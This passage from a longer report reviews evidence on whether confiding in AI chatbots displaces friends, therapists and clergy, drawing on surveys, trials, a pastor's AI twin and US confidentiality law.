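Everyone in the trial was willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People whose only confidant is a chatbot might refuse that offer, so the trial probably included few of them and can't show how going without AI would affect them. They could gain the most, if the chatbot has been keeping them from other people, or they could lose their only confidant.

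### Lost favours and lost confidences

Only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Suppose a participant normally has ten conversations a day with ChatGPT (an invented number). In 14 days she gives up 140 of them, of which four or five would have been personal and the rest about things like work, shopping and recipes. Her extra contact with people is more likely to come from giving up the impersonal conversations, because there are so many more of them.

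But a small share of conversations could account for a larger share of the effect. An hour spent telling ChatGPT about a failing marriage might replace an evening with a friend, while a recipe question might replace a text message. The 3.2% may also leave out some confiding, since a frightened question about a lump or a bullying manager could have been counted as health or work. The 126 participants who said they had never used AI for social purposes could help separate these explanations. If giving up AI made them less lonely too, the reason could not be that they had stopped confiding in it. But a group that size is too small to reveal an effect of 0.1 SD, so the comparison would need a much larger trial.

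Asking AI for everyday help may indirectly reduce how much people confide in each other, even if they never confide in the AI. Nobody has tested this, but a woman who rings her father to ask how long to roast a chicken may end up telling him that she is worried about her job. If she asks ChatGPT instead, she loses that unplanned chance to confide in him.

### Small effects over a few weeks

The trials that gave people a chatbot found little or no change in contact with others, while the trial that took AI away found some. Both results may be right, because ten minutes of assigned conversation adds to someone's day without replacing anything in particular. Established users have had months or years to let AI take over things they once asked of other people. In Zhao's trial, giving up ChatGPT reduced loneliness more among people who had used it for longer, which fits this explanation. The amount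 of time they spent on it each day made no difference to the effect.

Across these trials, the average effects on loneliness and satisfaction with social life are about 0.2 SD or less. Effects on what people say they want from AI are sometimes clearer. In the British trial, emotional conversations increased reliance on AI and interest in AI companionship. People's preferences might change before their behaviour does, or might return to what they were once the daily conversations stop. No trial here has lasted long enough to tell, as the longest assigned AI use for six weeks. Only surveys have followed users for a year.

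The trials also provide little evidence that vulnerable people are affected most. Ibrahim and colleagues found no larger effects among people with weaker social ties, and Guingrich and Graziano found none among people who were lonelier or had more mental health problems. But both teams recruited from the general population through a website for paid research, so they probably had few seriously isolated participants. Averages can also hide effects on a minority. In the British trial, 23% of people became sadder about the week's conversations ending even as they came to like the AI less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who discussed emotional matters instead of politics, one more showed this pattern.

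No trial has yet varied confiding itself and followed people's contact with others for a year. Such a trial could recruit people who already use an AI assistant and ask a randomly chosen half not to discuss their private troubles with it, while still using it for everything else. The other half would use it as usual. Researchers would then record how often people in each half confided in friends, family, therapists and clergy, and how lonely they felt. This would separate the effect of giving up confiding in AI from the effect of losing its help with other things, such as recipes.

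The experiment would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD, a simple comparison needs about 3,100 people who stay to the end. If only 37% returned after a year, as in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the researchers would have to start with about 8,500, though adjusting for participants' initial loneliness would reduce this number. Software can block a website but not particular topics of conversation, so the researchers would have to rely partly on participants to follow the rules. They would also need to let anyone in a crisis use any available help, including the AI.

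## Does AI keep people from therapists or bring them to one?

AI probably draws some people away from therapy and helps others start or continue it, but surveys can't show which group is larger. The best evidence that it leads people to therapy comes from England, where mental health services that put a chatbot on their websites received more referrals. Many other people who confide in AI have no therapist for it to replace.

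### People with no therapist to give up

McBain and colleagues note that four in ten US teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year report receiving no mental health services, and that the gap in care is wider for anxiety disorders. The policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* links the use of AI for mental health to long waiting times in the United Kingdom, the cost of therapy in China and a shortage of psychiatrists in Kenya, which has roughly 100.

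KFF (2026) polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. The share was 30% among people without health insurance and 14% among people with it. Insured and uninsured people were equally likely to ask AI about their physical health, so the gap may reflect how hard it is to pay for therapy in particular. Part of the gap is due to age, though, because uninsured adults tend to be younger, and 28% of adults under 30 had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and over.

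KFF's percentages imply that roughly four in five of the people who asked AI about their mental health were insured, since about one American adult in ten has no insurance. Some of those with insurance will still have been unable to find a therapist who took it, or to afford their share of the bill.

KFF also asked people who had used AI for any kind of health advice, physical or mental, why they had done so. The cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for 19%, and not having a regular provider or being unable to get an appointment was a major reason for 18%. Among users under 30, these shares were 29% and 38%. But 65% of all users said they wanted quick information or support, and 36% felt more comfortable looking things up in private. An affordable therapist who is available next week would not meet the needs of people who want an immediate answer or are ashamed to ask.

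A later KFF poll also suggests that lack of access explains only part of AI's appeal. In May 2026, 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024, and the share was about three in ten at every income level. Use is also common in the Netherlands, where basic health insurance is compulsory and covers mental health treatment. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a study in which 38% of 771 Dutch adults with a current or past mental health condition had talked to generative AI about psychological complaints.

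People who confide in AI while they wait for a therapist could still end up using it instead of one. A man who has waited five months for therapy might feel well enough after talking to a chatbot to turn down the appointment when it comes, even though his improvement may be only temporary.

### How many would have gone anyway?

In KFF's March poll, 42% of the people who had asked AI about their mental health said they later followed up with a mental health professional. The figure comes from 234 people and has a margin of error of plus or minus eight percentage points, but its main weakness is the lack of a comparison figure.

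The poll's 42% doesn't show whether chatbots lead more or fewer people to see a professional, because it doesn't measure how many would have gone without the chatbot. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about their mental health and 42 then see a professional. If 30 would have gone anyway, the chatbot raised the number by 12. If 50 would have gone, it lowered the number by 8. If 42 would have gone, it may have made no difference, or it may have sent some people to a professional and kept the same number from going.

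Many of the 42% were probably in therapy already. In another American survey, 27% of people who used AI for their mental health at least weekly were also seeing a professional at the time. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a panic attack and then sees her therapist at their usual appointment could truthfully say she followed up.

Young adults are more likely than older adults to ask AI about their mental health, but those who ask don't seem less likely to see a professional afterwards. KFF reports that 28% of adults under 30 had asked AI about their mental health, and 16% had asked and then not seen a professional. About 43% of those who asked therefore went on to see one, almost exactly the figure for all ages. The 16% is more than twice the share among people aged 50 and over, but this seems to be because more young people ask AI.

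KFF found that 7% of adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional mental health care. That is more than four in ten of those who had asked it about their mental health. The answers could have led them to seek care or to go without it.

Some people ask AI about their physical health instead of asking a doctor. QOSHE's *New findings from this Gallup poll show how Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of American adults had used AI for health information in the past month, and describes Tiffany Davis, who asks ChatGPT about symptoms from her weight-loss injections instead of calling her doctor. But a question about a side effect takes a few minutes, while therapy usually takes months, so people might readily use AI in place of a call to their doctor and still keep their therapist.

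### Clients, former clients and heavy users

A survey led by Michiko Ueda of Syracuse University asked more directly about changes in therapy (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026, *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*). It covered 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. The invitation mentioned seeking help for mental health but not AI, which made AI enthusiasts less likely to sign up. Of the respondents, 638 (35%) used AI at least once in a typical week to discuss or deal with their mental health.

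Of these weekly users, 511 had seen a mental health professional at some point in their lives. The team asked them whether they had seen professionals less, more or about the same amount since they began using AI for this purpose.

| AI users who had ever seen a professional | People | Less | About the same | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Seeing a professional now | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
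| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Other AI users | 428 | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

In total, 145 people went to therapy less and 73 went more, but this may not mean that AI replaced therapy. Of the 145, 118 were no longer in therapy, and people normally stop at some point because they have recovered, moved, run out of money or disliked the therapist. A woman who finished treatment for panic attacks in 2023 and started talking to ChatGPT about her worries in 2024 would correctly answer "less", even if AI had nothing to do with her leaving.

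Among people still in therapy, 44 went more often and 27 went less often. If AI made no difference and both answers were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 17, so the result is weak evidence that AI increases attendance. Some of the 44 may have had a crisis that led them both to start using AI and to book extra sessions.

Looking only at current clients also misses some of the harm the survey was meant to find, because it excludes the people most affected by substitution, those who left therapy because of AI. They are counted as former clients, so the 118 former clients who went less include both them and people whose treatment had ended for other reasons.

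If we accept all the answers from current clients, they show a gain of 17 people, which would disappear if 17 of the 118 former clients (14%) had stopped therapy because of AI. This leaves out the 29 former clients who said they went more, since they aren't seeing anyone now. If we count them too, it would take 46 of the 118 (39%). These sums count people, not appointments, but they show that whether AI reduced therapy overall depends heavily on why people had stopped, which the team didn't ask.

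The survey included a possible comparison group of 756 people who had seen a professional at some point but didn't use AI weekly for their mental health. It didn't ask them how their visits had changed over the past year or two, which would have shown how often people leave therapy without AI. The published totals allow only a cruder comparison, in which 34% of the AI users who had ever seen a professional were still seeing one, compared with 30% of the others. The difference could be chance, and people in distress are more likely both to use AI and to stay in therapy. Still, if AI had led a large share of its users to quit therapy, their percentage should have been lower than the others', when it was in fact slightly higher.

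Heavy users are more worrying because half said they saw professionals less. Ueda and colleagues counted people as heavy users if they used AI for their mental health every day, for at least 30 minutes on five or six days a week, or for at least an hour on three or four days. Only 83 heavy users had ever seen a professional, so the true share who went less could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 61%. The team doesn't report how many of the 83 were former clients. Some may have become heavy users because their therapy had ended and they wanted to keep talking.

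Even so, these are people for whom giving up therapy could be dangerous. People who had thought about suicide in the past year had 2.4 times other people's odds of being heavy users. Heavy users were also the only group to rate seeking help from AI as highly as seeking help from a professional (5.6 compared with 5.3 on a seven-point scale, not a significant difference). Their opinion of therapists was no lower than other people's, so those who leave therapy may do so because they see no need to pay for something they can get at home.

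Among the 66 people who said they had no close friends, 36% saw professionals less and 5% saw them more, while among those with friends, 27% saw them less and 16% saw them more. The group without close friends is small, but if the pattern is real, AI may be replacing the only person some of them could confide in.

The survey also relied on people's memory of how often they had gone, and its respondents came from a commercial panel, whose members probably use AI more than most people do. That may partly explain why 35% of them used AI for their mental health every week, while KFF found that only 16% of adults had done so at any point in a year.

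### Young adults who also talk to friends and family

A newer survey in JAMA Network Open compared AI users with other people. Russell and colleagues (2026), from Rutgers University and Harvard Medical School, questioned 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. Of these, 34% had at some time used a chatbot for mental health support, and 27% had done so in the past month, according to the Russian medical site Medical Insider.

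People who had used a chatbot in the past month were 50% more likely to seek support from friends and 63% more likely to seek it from family, the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal reports. These figures are probably increases in odds, like the study's other results, and odds make the difference look bigger than it is. If half of non-users turned to friends, 50% higher odds would mean 60% of chatbot users did. The researchers found no significant link between using a chatbot and seeking professional help.

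The difference between friends and professionals arises because somebody in distress can text a friend, ring her mother and open ChatGPT within an hour for free, but can't see a therapist that quickly or cheaply. Among young people who had used AI for support, 58.4% valued being able to use it at any time, 49.6% felt less judged than by people and 35.9% mentioned that it cost less than therapy.

The absence of a link between chatbot use and professional help is hard to interpret. Recent chatbot users had 2.29 times the odds of significant depressive symptoms, and depressed people generally have more reason to see a professional, so one might expect chatbot users to get more professional help. If they don't, AI could be taking its place. But a lack of money could also both keep a young man from seeing a therapist and lead him to use a chatbot, in which case removing the chatbot would leave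 him with no help.

Other surveys, including the one by McBain and colleagues, do find that people who use AI for their mental health are more likely to have seen a health professional about it. Ueda and colleagues found that people in therapy had 2.1 times the odds of using AI compared with people who had never seen a professional, after adjusting for symptoms and suicidal thoughts. Former clients had 1.9 times the odds. Therapy may get people used to talking about their feelings, and they then continue with a chatbot.

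Nearly 3% of adolescents in one survey in England had turned to AI chatbots for mental health support, with higher rates among marginalised and vulnerable young people. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports that AI appears to supplement these young people's other sources of help rather than replace them. Using both kinds of help rules out complete replacement, but not partial replacement. For example, a girl might still see the school counsellor but tell only the chatbot about her worst problems.

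### A chatbot on the clinic's website

The strongest evidence that AI can bring people to a therapist comes from Limbic Access, a chatbot that does much less than ChatGPT. NHS Talking Therapies, a free service in England for people with anxiety or depression, lets patients refer themselves without seeing a doctor, usually by filling in a web form. Some local services replaced the form with Limbic Access, which asks people about their symptoms in conversation and then sends the referral to the clinic.

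*Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) covered 129,400 patients at 28 services, some of which used a self-referral chatbot while the others used forms and other methods. Over three months, referrals rose by 15% at services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others. A service that had been getting 1,000 referrals would therefore get about 1,150 with the chatbot, roughly 8% more than the 1,060 it would get without it.

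The increase was larger among groups that tend to use therapy less. At services with the chatbot, referrals from ethnic minorities rose by 29%, with increases of 40% among Black patients and 39% among Asian patients. Referrals from nonbinary people rose by 179%, but they are such a small share of patients that a modest number of extra referrals can produce a large percentage increase.

The team also analysed written feedback from about 42,000 people. Some liked not having to deal with a person, and others said the chatbot had made them realise that they needed treatment. The first response is consistent with experiments in which people were less afraid of being judged by a machine. Fear of judgment is usually a reason to expect AI to replace therapists, since people who dread a therapist's judgment may prefer to stay with the chatbot. Here it had the opposite effect, because the chatbot was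 designed to refer people to a clinic.

The comparison services make this better evidence than the surveys, since a national advertising campaign or a hard winter should have affected both groups. But the services weren't randomly chosen to get the chatbot, and those that bought it may also have been doing other things to attract patients, such as working with local community groups. Most of the researchers worked for Limbic, the company that sells the chatbot, so an independent replication would be very useful.

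The study also counted referrals, not completed courses of therapy. If a clinic gets 8% more referrals and hires no more therapists, its waiting list grows. The new patients may be people who needed help and would otherwise never have asked for it, but they and everyone behind them will wait longer.

AI might also help people get more from the therapy they already have. *Generative AI-Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement in Group Therapy* (Habicht et al., 2025) studied 244 patients in group therapy at five NHS services. For exercises between sessions, 150 used an AI app and 94 used ordinary worksheets. The app users attended more sessions, dropped out less and recovered more often. The same company made the app, and patients weren't randomly assigned to it, so those who used it may have been more motivated to begin with.

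Both products belong to a clinic, and everyone who uses them already has a therapist or is in the process of getting one. A general-purpose assistant can recommend therapy to someone who confides in it, but it usually can't book the appointment. The English results show what AI can do when booking is easy, so we may learn little from them about people who confide in ChatGPT.

### Why appointment counts can mislead

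Insurance claims and clinic records don't rely on people's memories, but they can miss substitution where therapists have waiting lists, because the next person in the queue can take the place of a client who quits. The records would show a fall in appointments if many clients left and nobody replaced them. But a therapist with 25 weekly slots and 40 people waiting could lose five clients to ChatGPT and still fill all 25 slots the following month.

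In that case, when some people use AI instead of therapy, other people get their appointments. Patients as a group may be better off if the five who left are doing well enough with a chatbot and the five who replace them are badly ill, but they are worse off if the five who left were heavy users with suicidal thoughts. The total number of appointments is the same either way, so researchers would need to follow individual patients through the records and know which of them used AI.

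The length of waiting lists would be better evidence, because they would shorten if people stopped asking for therapy. But they also shorten when a service hires more staff or tightens its criteria, and lengthen when more people become ill.

Appointment counts can also miss delay. In KFF's poll, 41% of those who had used AI for health advice said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. If a depressed man talks to a chatbot for eight months and then finds a therapist, he will be counted as a new patient like any other. He will have had eight more months of depression than if he had gone at once, unless he would have put it off anyway.

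### How good is the substitute?

Giving up therapy for AI harms a patient only if the AI helps less than the therapy did. The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College trained on conversations written with the help of mental health experts. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

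Among participants with depression, scores on a 0-to-27 depression questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. The researchers estimated the effect at about 0.85 SD, which is large. Anxiety and eating problems also improved. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in other studies rate theirs with a therapist.

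However, a waiting list is a weak comparison. In the trials with trauma survivors, even writing about a dull subject helped more than being on a waiting list. Some of Therabot's effect may therefore come from having something to do every day and expecting it to help. Older chatbots, many of which followed scripts, did less well across a wider range of trials. *The therapeutic effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based chatbots in alleviation of depressive and anxiety symptoms in short-course treatments* (Zhong et al., 2024) pooled 18 randomised trials with 3,477 participants. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 SD and anxiety by 0.19 SD, but neither benefit was detectable three months later.

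The Therabot trial's waiting list is a better comparison for some chatbot users than for others. It is roughly right for an uninsured woman who can't afford a therapist, because she would otherwise get nothing. The trial is much less informative about a client who cancels her sessions to use a chatbot, because she is giving up therapy.

*The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Spytska, 2025) compared a chatbot called Friend with human therapists among 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. On one scale, anxiety fell by 30% with the chatbot and 45% with a therapist. On another, it fell by 35% and 50%.

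The chatbot thus achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that therapy did. Its true share could be smaller, because the study had no untreated group. If the women's anxiety would have fallen by 15% without treatment (an invented figure), then on the first scale the chatbot added 15 points of improvement and the therapist added 30, so the chatbot's effect was half as large. The women were also living through a war, so the results may not apply to a student with exam nerves. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap.

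On these figures, a client who swaps a therapist for a chatbot loses some benefit, but a person who had no therapist gains at least as much from the chatbot. If the chatbot provides half the benefit of therapy, the loss and the gain are equal. If it provides two-thirds, the gain is twice the loss. This assumes that the two people are equally ill and that both use a chatbot as good as the one in the study.

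Most people who confide in AI use general-purpose assistants rather than a therapy chatbot like Therabot. No clinician supervises those assistants, whereas the Therabot team monitored participants' messages and could step in if someone was in danger. A trial of a therapy chatbot therefore can't establish how well a client would do after replacing her therapist with ChatGPT. To find out, researchers could recruit people who are already thinking of stopping therapy, randomly offer some of them a few more months of it for free, and let everyone use AI as they liked.

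## Does AI take the place of clergy?

Researchers have barely measured whether people who confide in AI see clergy less. Surveys measure whether people trust AI's spiritual advice or how often they seek it, and much of the other evidence comes from clergy and users describing their own experience. Religious people seem to add AI to the advisers they already have, but no study has compared how often the same people talked to clergy before and after they started using AI.

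### Trusting AI and worrying about it

Barna Group, an American company that studies religion, surveyed 1,514 American adults in November 2025. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 30% of them considered spiritual advice from AI as trustworthy as a pastor's. Among practising Christians (roughly, those who go to church at least monthly and say their faith is very important to them), 34% agreed and 60% disagreed. Younger adults agreed more often (39% of Gen Z and 44% of millennials).

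Someone who trusts neither AI nor pastors could also say that the two give equally trustworthy advice, so the 30% may include many people who would never have taken a problem to a pastor. This is less likely to explain the answers of practising Christians, who have a pastor to ask.

| | Practising Christians | Pastors |
|---|---|---|
| Would trust AI with their spiritual growth | 48% | 12% |
| Worry about AI misinterpreting scripture | 83% | 94% |
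| Worry about AI acting as a replacement for God | 65% | 79% |
| Worry about AI replacing pastors or spiritual leaders | 72% | 63% |

Pastors were more worried than practising Christians about scripture and God, but less worried that AI would replace pastors. The percentages imply that at least 20% of practising Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth but also worry that it will replace pastors. Some of them may think they can use AI sensibly but other people won't.

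Barna produced the research with Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches and has a vice president of AI, according to Crosswalk Headlines' *AI Is Becoming More Popular Among Pastors*. Gloo stands to gain if churches believe their members are open to AI. The results include plenty of worry as well as trust, so they don't simply promote AI, but an independent survey would be useful.

### Do religious people ask AI instead of clergy?

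*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that people who are more religious seek moral advice from AI more often. The team surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September, recruiting them through Prolific and balancing each sample by sex, age, ethnicity and politics. Participants reported how often they asked a chatbot for moral advice, prayed and attended services, each on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). The team averaged the answers on prayer and attendance to measure religious behaviour.

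The correlation between religious behaviour and seeking advice from AI was 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second. After the team controlled for age, education, income, social status and political leaning, each extra point of religious behaviour was associated with a 0.30-point increase in seeking advice from AI in both studies. At that rate, someone with the highest possible score for religious behaviour would score 1.8 points higher on seeking advice from AI than someone who never prayed or went to services.

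Religious people also sought moral advice more often from 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. This general habit accounted for about 81% of the link in the first study and 66% in the second. They were also more willing to see chatbots as moral authorities, which accounted for a smaller part of the link. Zheng and colleagues conclude that AI complements other sources of guidance.

The main analysis can't test whether religious people also consult clergy more, which would favour complementarity, because the team left three explicitly religious sources out of its measure of advice-seeking to avoid overlap with its measure of religiosity. But religious people would be expected to consult clergy more than other people do even without AI. For example, a woman who used to ask her priest for advice every week might now ask him once a month and a chatbot every week. She would still ask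 both more often than a neighbour who never goes to church, so a one-time survey would make the chatbot look like an addition to the priest.

People in the second study also reported how easily they could get advice from each source. Among the more religiously active, those with better access to other sources asked AI for advice more often. We would expect the opposite if AI mainly filled a gap for believers with nobody else to ask. But the pattern did not hold when the researchers used people's own ratings of how religious they were instead of their religious activity, or their interest in AI advice instead of how often they sought it. Some people also tend to choose high numbers on any scale, which would make them appear to pray more, ask everyone more and ask AI more.

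### What users and chaplains describe

Accounts from users suggest that some had no clergy to give up. In *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, DeRose (2026) describes users including a conservative Christian in Texas, a Jewish man from California and a practitioner of witchcraft in Virginia. People who practise witchcraft often do so alone, so AI may not be replacing anyone for them. DeRose calls those who use AI for religious and spiritual reasons a small but devoted group.

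Others turn to AI after a religious leader has let them down. *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes a family in Chennai, India, whose 27-year-old relative died in a car crash. A well-known guru told her mother that the death was due to karma. The family then turned to chatbots, which the dead woman's aunt, Kripa Vaidyanathan, found easier because "ChatGPT is not judging you". They have since found a guru they consider compassionate, though Vaidyanathan says his time is limited and AI is always available. The chatbots may have replaced the first guru for a while, but the family still looked for another.

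Chaplains, who provide spiritual care in places such as hospitals, expect AI to help with paperwork more than with patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care* (Winiger, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The panel included chaplains, their managers, academics and specialists in the ethics and theology of AI. Of the 149 people invited, 102 completed the first round and 83 the second.

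In the second round, 95% of panellists with an opinion agreed that AI can already help with administrative and routine tasks. Only 42% agreed that it can help with direct patient engagement, and 42% said the same of rituals. The panel ranked loss of human connection as the greatest risk, and 46% thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks. Panellists agreed more about the limits chaplains should set on AI than about the theological reasons for them.

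The top benefit the panel agreed on was better screening and triage, which could help chaplains find the patients who most need them. If AI identified a dying man who wanted to talk about his faith but hadn't asked for anyone, it would lead to a human conversation. But these are the opinions of people whose own work is at stake, and they don't show what happens to patients.

### A pastor's digital twin

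Justin Lester, a Baptist pastor in Vallejo, California, has built a chatbot that imitates him. He trained this "twin" on almost two million words from his sermons, podcasts, books, text messages and emails. People can type to it or call it and hear a simulation of his voice. The twin has talked with hundreds of people and is busiest around eleven at night, according to a *New York Times* profile cited in *Your Congregation Does Not Need a Second You* (Levenstrong, 2026).

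Lester wrote thousands of words of instructions for his AI twin, telling it to speak in the first person, validate people's feelings and finish with "a grace-filled mic drop". The twin recounts Lester's suicide attempt as its own. In one conversation that lasted until dawn, someone asked whether they would lose their salvation if they lived as a woman instead of a man. Lester read the conversation the next morning and said the twin had answered exactly as he would have.

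The twin also refers some people to humans. If someone raises suicide or abuse, it tells them to call the pastor, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Vallejo pastor creates AI version of himself to help preach* (2026). When a CNN reporter told it he felt lonely, it told him to "reach out to one person" that day. One reply to a reporter can't show how often the twin gives such advice, or how often people take it.

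Lester learns about his congregation from what people tell his chatbots. Bucar (2026) reports in *Why did a pastor say he almost died from listening to a chatbot?* that he checks the twin's transcripts every morning. More than 30 churches use PastorGPT, a system he built that other pastors can train on their own sermons. It gives pastors anonymised themes from what people confide. Lester told Bhutani (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, that it had detected a surge in teenagers talking about bullying, so he built a lesson around the topic.

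In a sense, AI complemented the pastor here, because teenagers who had confided in a chatbot got a response from a person. But a lesson for everyone doesn't replace talking to the child being bullied, and the pastor can't identify that child from anonymised themes. Transcripts might help him do so, but they could also expose people who chose the twin to avoid him, especially if they included names. Breanah Drake, who coordinates events at the church, told CNN that she uses the twin for questions she is too embarrassed to ask Lester.

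Lester told Deseret News (2025) that AI had also saved him about five hours a week by handling emails, scheduling and other administration. He says he can now spend 20 minutes on a hospital visit instead of five. The church could also hire a counsellor and someone to care for new members instead of another preacher. These gains come from using AI for office work, so a church could have them without a chatbot that people confide in.

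The clearest sign of substitution is a single incident that Levenstrong describes. After one service, a young woman shook hands with Lester, went out to her car and opened a chat with his twin on her phone while he watched. He said he didn't know why she hadn't just asked him. She may have preferred the twin, or she may have had a question she would otherwise have kept to herself.

Levenstrong, himself a pastor, and The Federalist's *If You're Using AI To Replace Christian Discipleship, You're A Bad Pastor* (2026) both argue that the twin replaces other church members as well as its maker. Lester defends the twin by saying he can be present for only so many crises at once. Levenstrong answers that members of a congregation can pray together and sit with each other's grief. The Federalist adds that a church short of pastors should train new leaders, who learn by doing the work that the chatbot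 would take over. If they are right, counting visits to the pastor would miss some of the lost conversations, because those would have been with other church members.

Nobody has counted either kind of conversation. The church members CNN quoted about the twin all have jobs or official roles there, so they may be keener on it than other members are. A better test would introduce PastorGPT to new churches in random order and ask their members whom they had talked to about their troubles.

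### What clergy cannot delegate

Catholic confession is the clearest example of a conversation that a machine can't take over, because the Church requires a priest. The penitent, who must be sorry for their sins, tells them to the priest. He gives them a penance, such as prayers to say, and grants absolution, the words through which the Church teaches that God forgives them. A chatbot can respond to the same admission, but only a priest can absolve, and he does so in person. He must never reveal what he heard, and the law in many countries protects that secrecy.

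Catholics have objected when AI came close to taking the place of clergy. According to Zheng and colleagues, Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" in 2024 and removed its clerical title within two days after a public backlash. A chapel in Switzerland put an AI Jesus in its confessional booth as an art installation. Marco Schmid, a theologian there, told Brewminate that he was surprised by how seriously visitors took it and that some even thanked it.

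Catholics seem more comfortable with AI that answers questions about doctrine. Magisterium AI, which draws on 27,000 Church-related documents, has up to 100,000 monthly users by its maker's count, according to The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful*. But Pope Leo XIV has told priests that AI can't give a true homily because it can't share faith, and he has refused to have an AI version of himself.

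A Catholic who tells ChatGPT about an affair may feel relieved enough to put off confession, even if she knows that nobody has absolved her. Or she may find it easier to tell a priest because she has already put it into words. There seems to be no evidence on how often either happens.

Baptists such as Lester have no sacrament of confession and confess directly to God. Jews and Muslims also ask God for forgiveness without needing a rabbi or imam to absolve them, though they may go to one for guidance. Someone from these traditions who confides in a chatbot isn't skipping a required rite, so the objections are mostly about the relationship. Levenstrong sees the value of pastoral conversation in "being known by someone who can be changed by knowing you".

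Some traditions without confession to a priest still give a teacher a role that is hard to delegate to AI. Many Hindus consider a guru necessary for *moksha*, liberation from the cycle of birth and death. The Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda says AI may help with information and insight but can't "transmit spirituality" (Anis, 2026, *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI*). The Journal reports that one company has spent years developing an AI Buddhist priest called Emi Jido but has not released it, partly because of ethical questions.

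### Robot preachers and religious commitment

AI could also draw people away from clergy by weakening their ties to religion, even if they never confide in it. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) compared robot preachers with human ones at a Buddhist temple that had introduced a robot, in a randomized experiment at a Taoist temple, and in an online experiment. People found the robots less credible and were less religiously committed after hearing them.

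One explanation is that people believe a preacher partly because they see him make sacrifices for his faith, which a robot doesn't do. If so, a church that relied on AI preachers might slowly lose members, who would then see its clergy less. But people who find a machine unconvincing have less reason to confide in it instead of a pastor.

These experiments tested sermons, and advice given in private may work differently. Robot preachers are also rare. It is more common for pastors to use AI to help write their sermons, which roughly a quarter of American pastors do, up from 12% in 2024, according to Bhutani. Their congregations still hear the sermon from a person they know. Lester's twin is somewhere in between, a machine that tells a real man's story in his voice. A church member who has seen Lester at hospital bedsides may trust the twin because they trust him, but a stranger who finds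 it on Facebook has much less reason to trust it.

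## What do human carers provide besides listening?

Therapists and clergy take on duties when they hear a confidence, and courts or professional bodies can enforce many of them. Friends have almost no such legal duties, but they may bring dinner, and they may also benefit from being trusted. Someone who confides in an AI instead and changes nothing else loses most of this. AI companies have started to replace parts of it, for example by alerting a relative when a user seems suicidal.

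### Keeping secrets and breaking them

Confidentiality is a duty not to repeat what one has heard, while privilege is a rule that keeps a conversation out of court even when it would be useful evidence. Robbins's *Against an AI Privilege* lists four features that recognised privileges in the United States share: a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty of secrecy on the listener, a conversation held for the protected purpose, and a public interest that outweighs the lost evidence. The Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), after finding that nearly every state already had one and that clinicians thought treatment depended on it. Clergy have a similar privilege for spiritual confidences, such as those made in sacramental confession.

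Both kinds of secrecy have exceptions. Therapists must report suspected child abuse, while the rules for clergy vary by state, and many states exempt what someone says in confession. Therapists may also have to act when a patient threatens somebody, a duty that *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) traces to a California case. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who found him rational and let him go, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously endangers. By Lior's count, 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 permit it and four have no rule.

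| In the United States | Therapist | Clergy | Friend | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of secrecy | Law and professional ethics | Mostly religious rules | None in law | Its own terms and general privacy law |
| Privilege in court | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | No | None for ordinary chats |
| Threat to another person | Must act in 29 states, may act in 17 | Varies | Generally no duty | No settled duty, so companies set their own policies |
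| Who can discipline the listener | Licensing board | Religious body | Nobody | No licensing board, but regulators and courts can act |

Licensing matters most when care goes wrong. A woman whose therapist gossips about her can complain to a licensing board that could end his career. She has no such board if a chatbot treats her badly, though she can sue. One plaintiff argues that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice*.

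The table also shows that people give up few legal protections when they confide in an AI instead of a friend, because the other side in a lawsuit can call the friend as a witness. But the AI company may have a full record of the conversation, while the friend can repeat only what she remembers.

### AI chats in court

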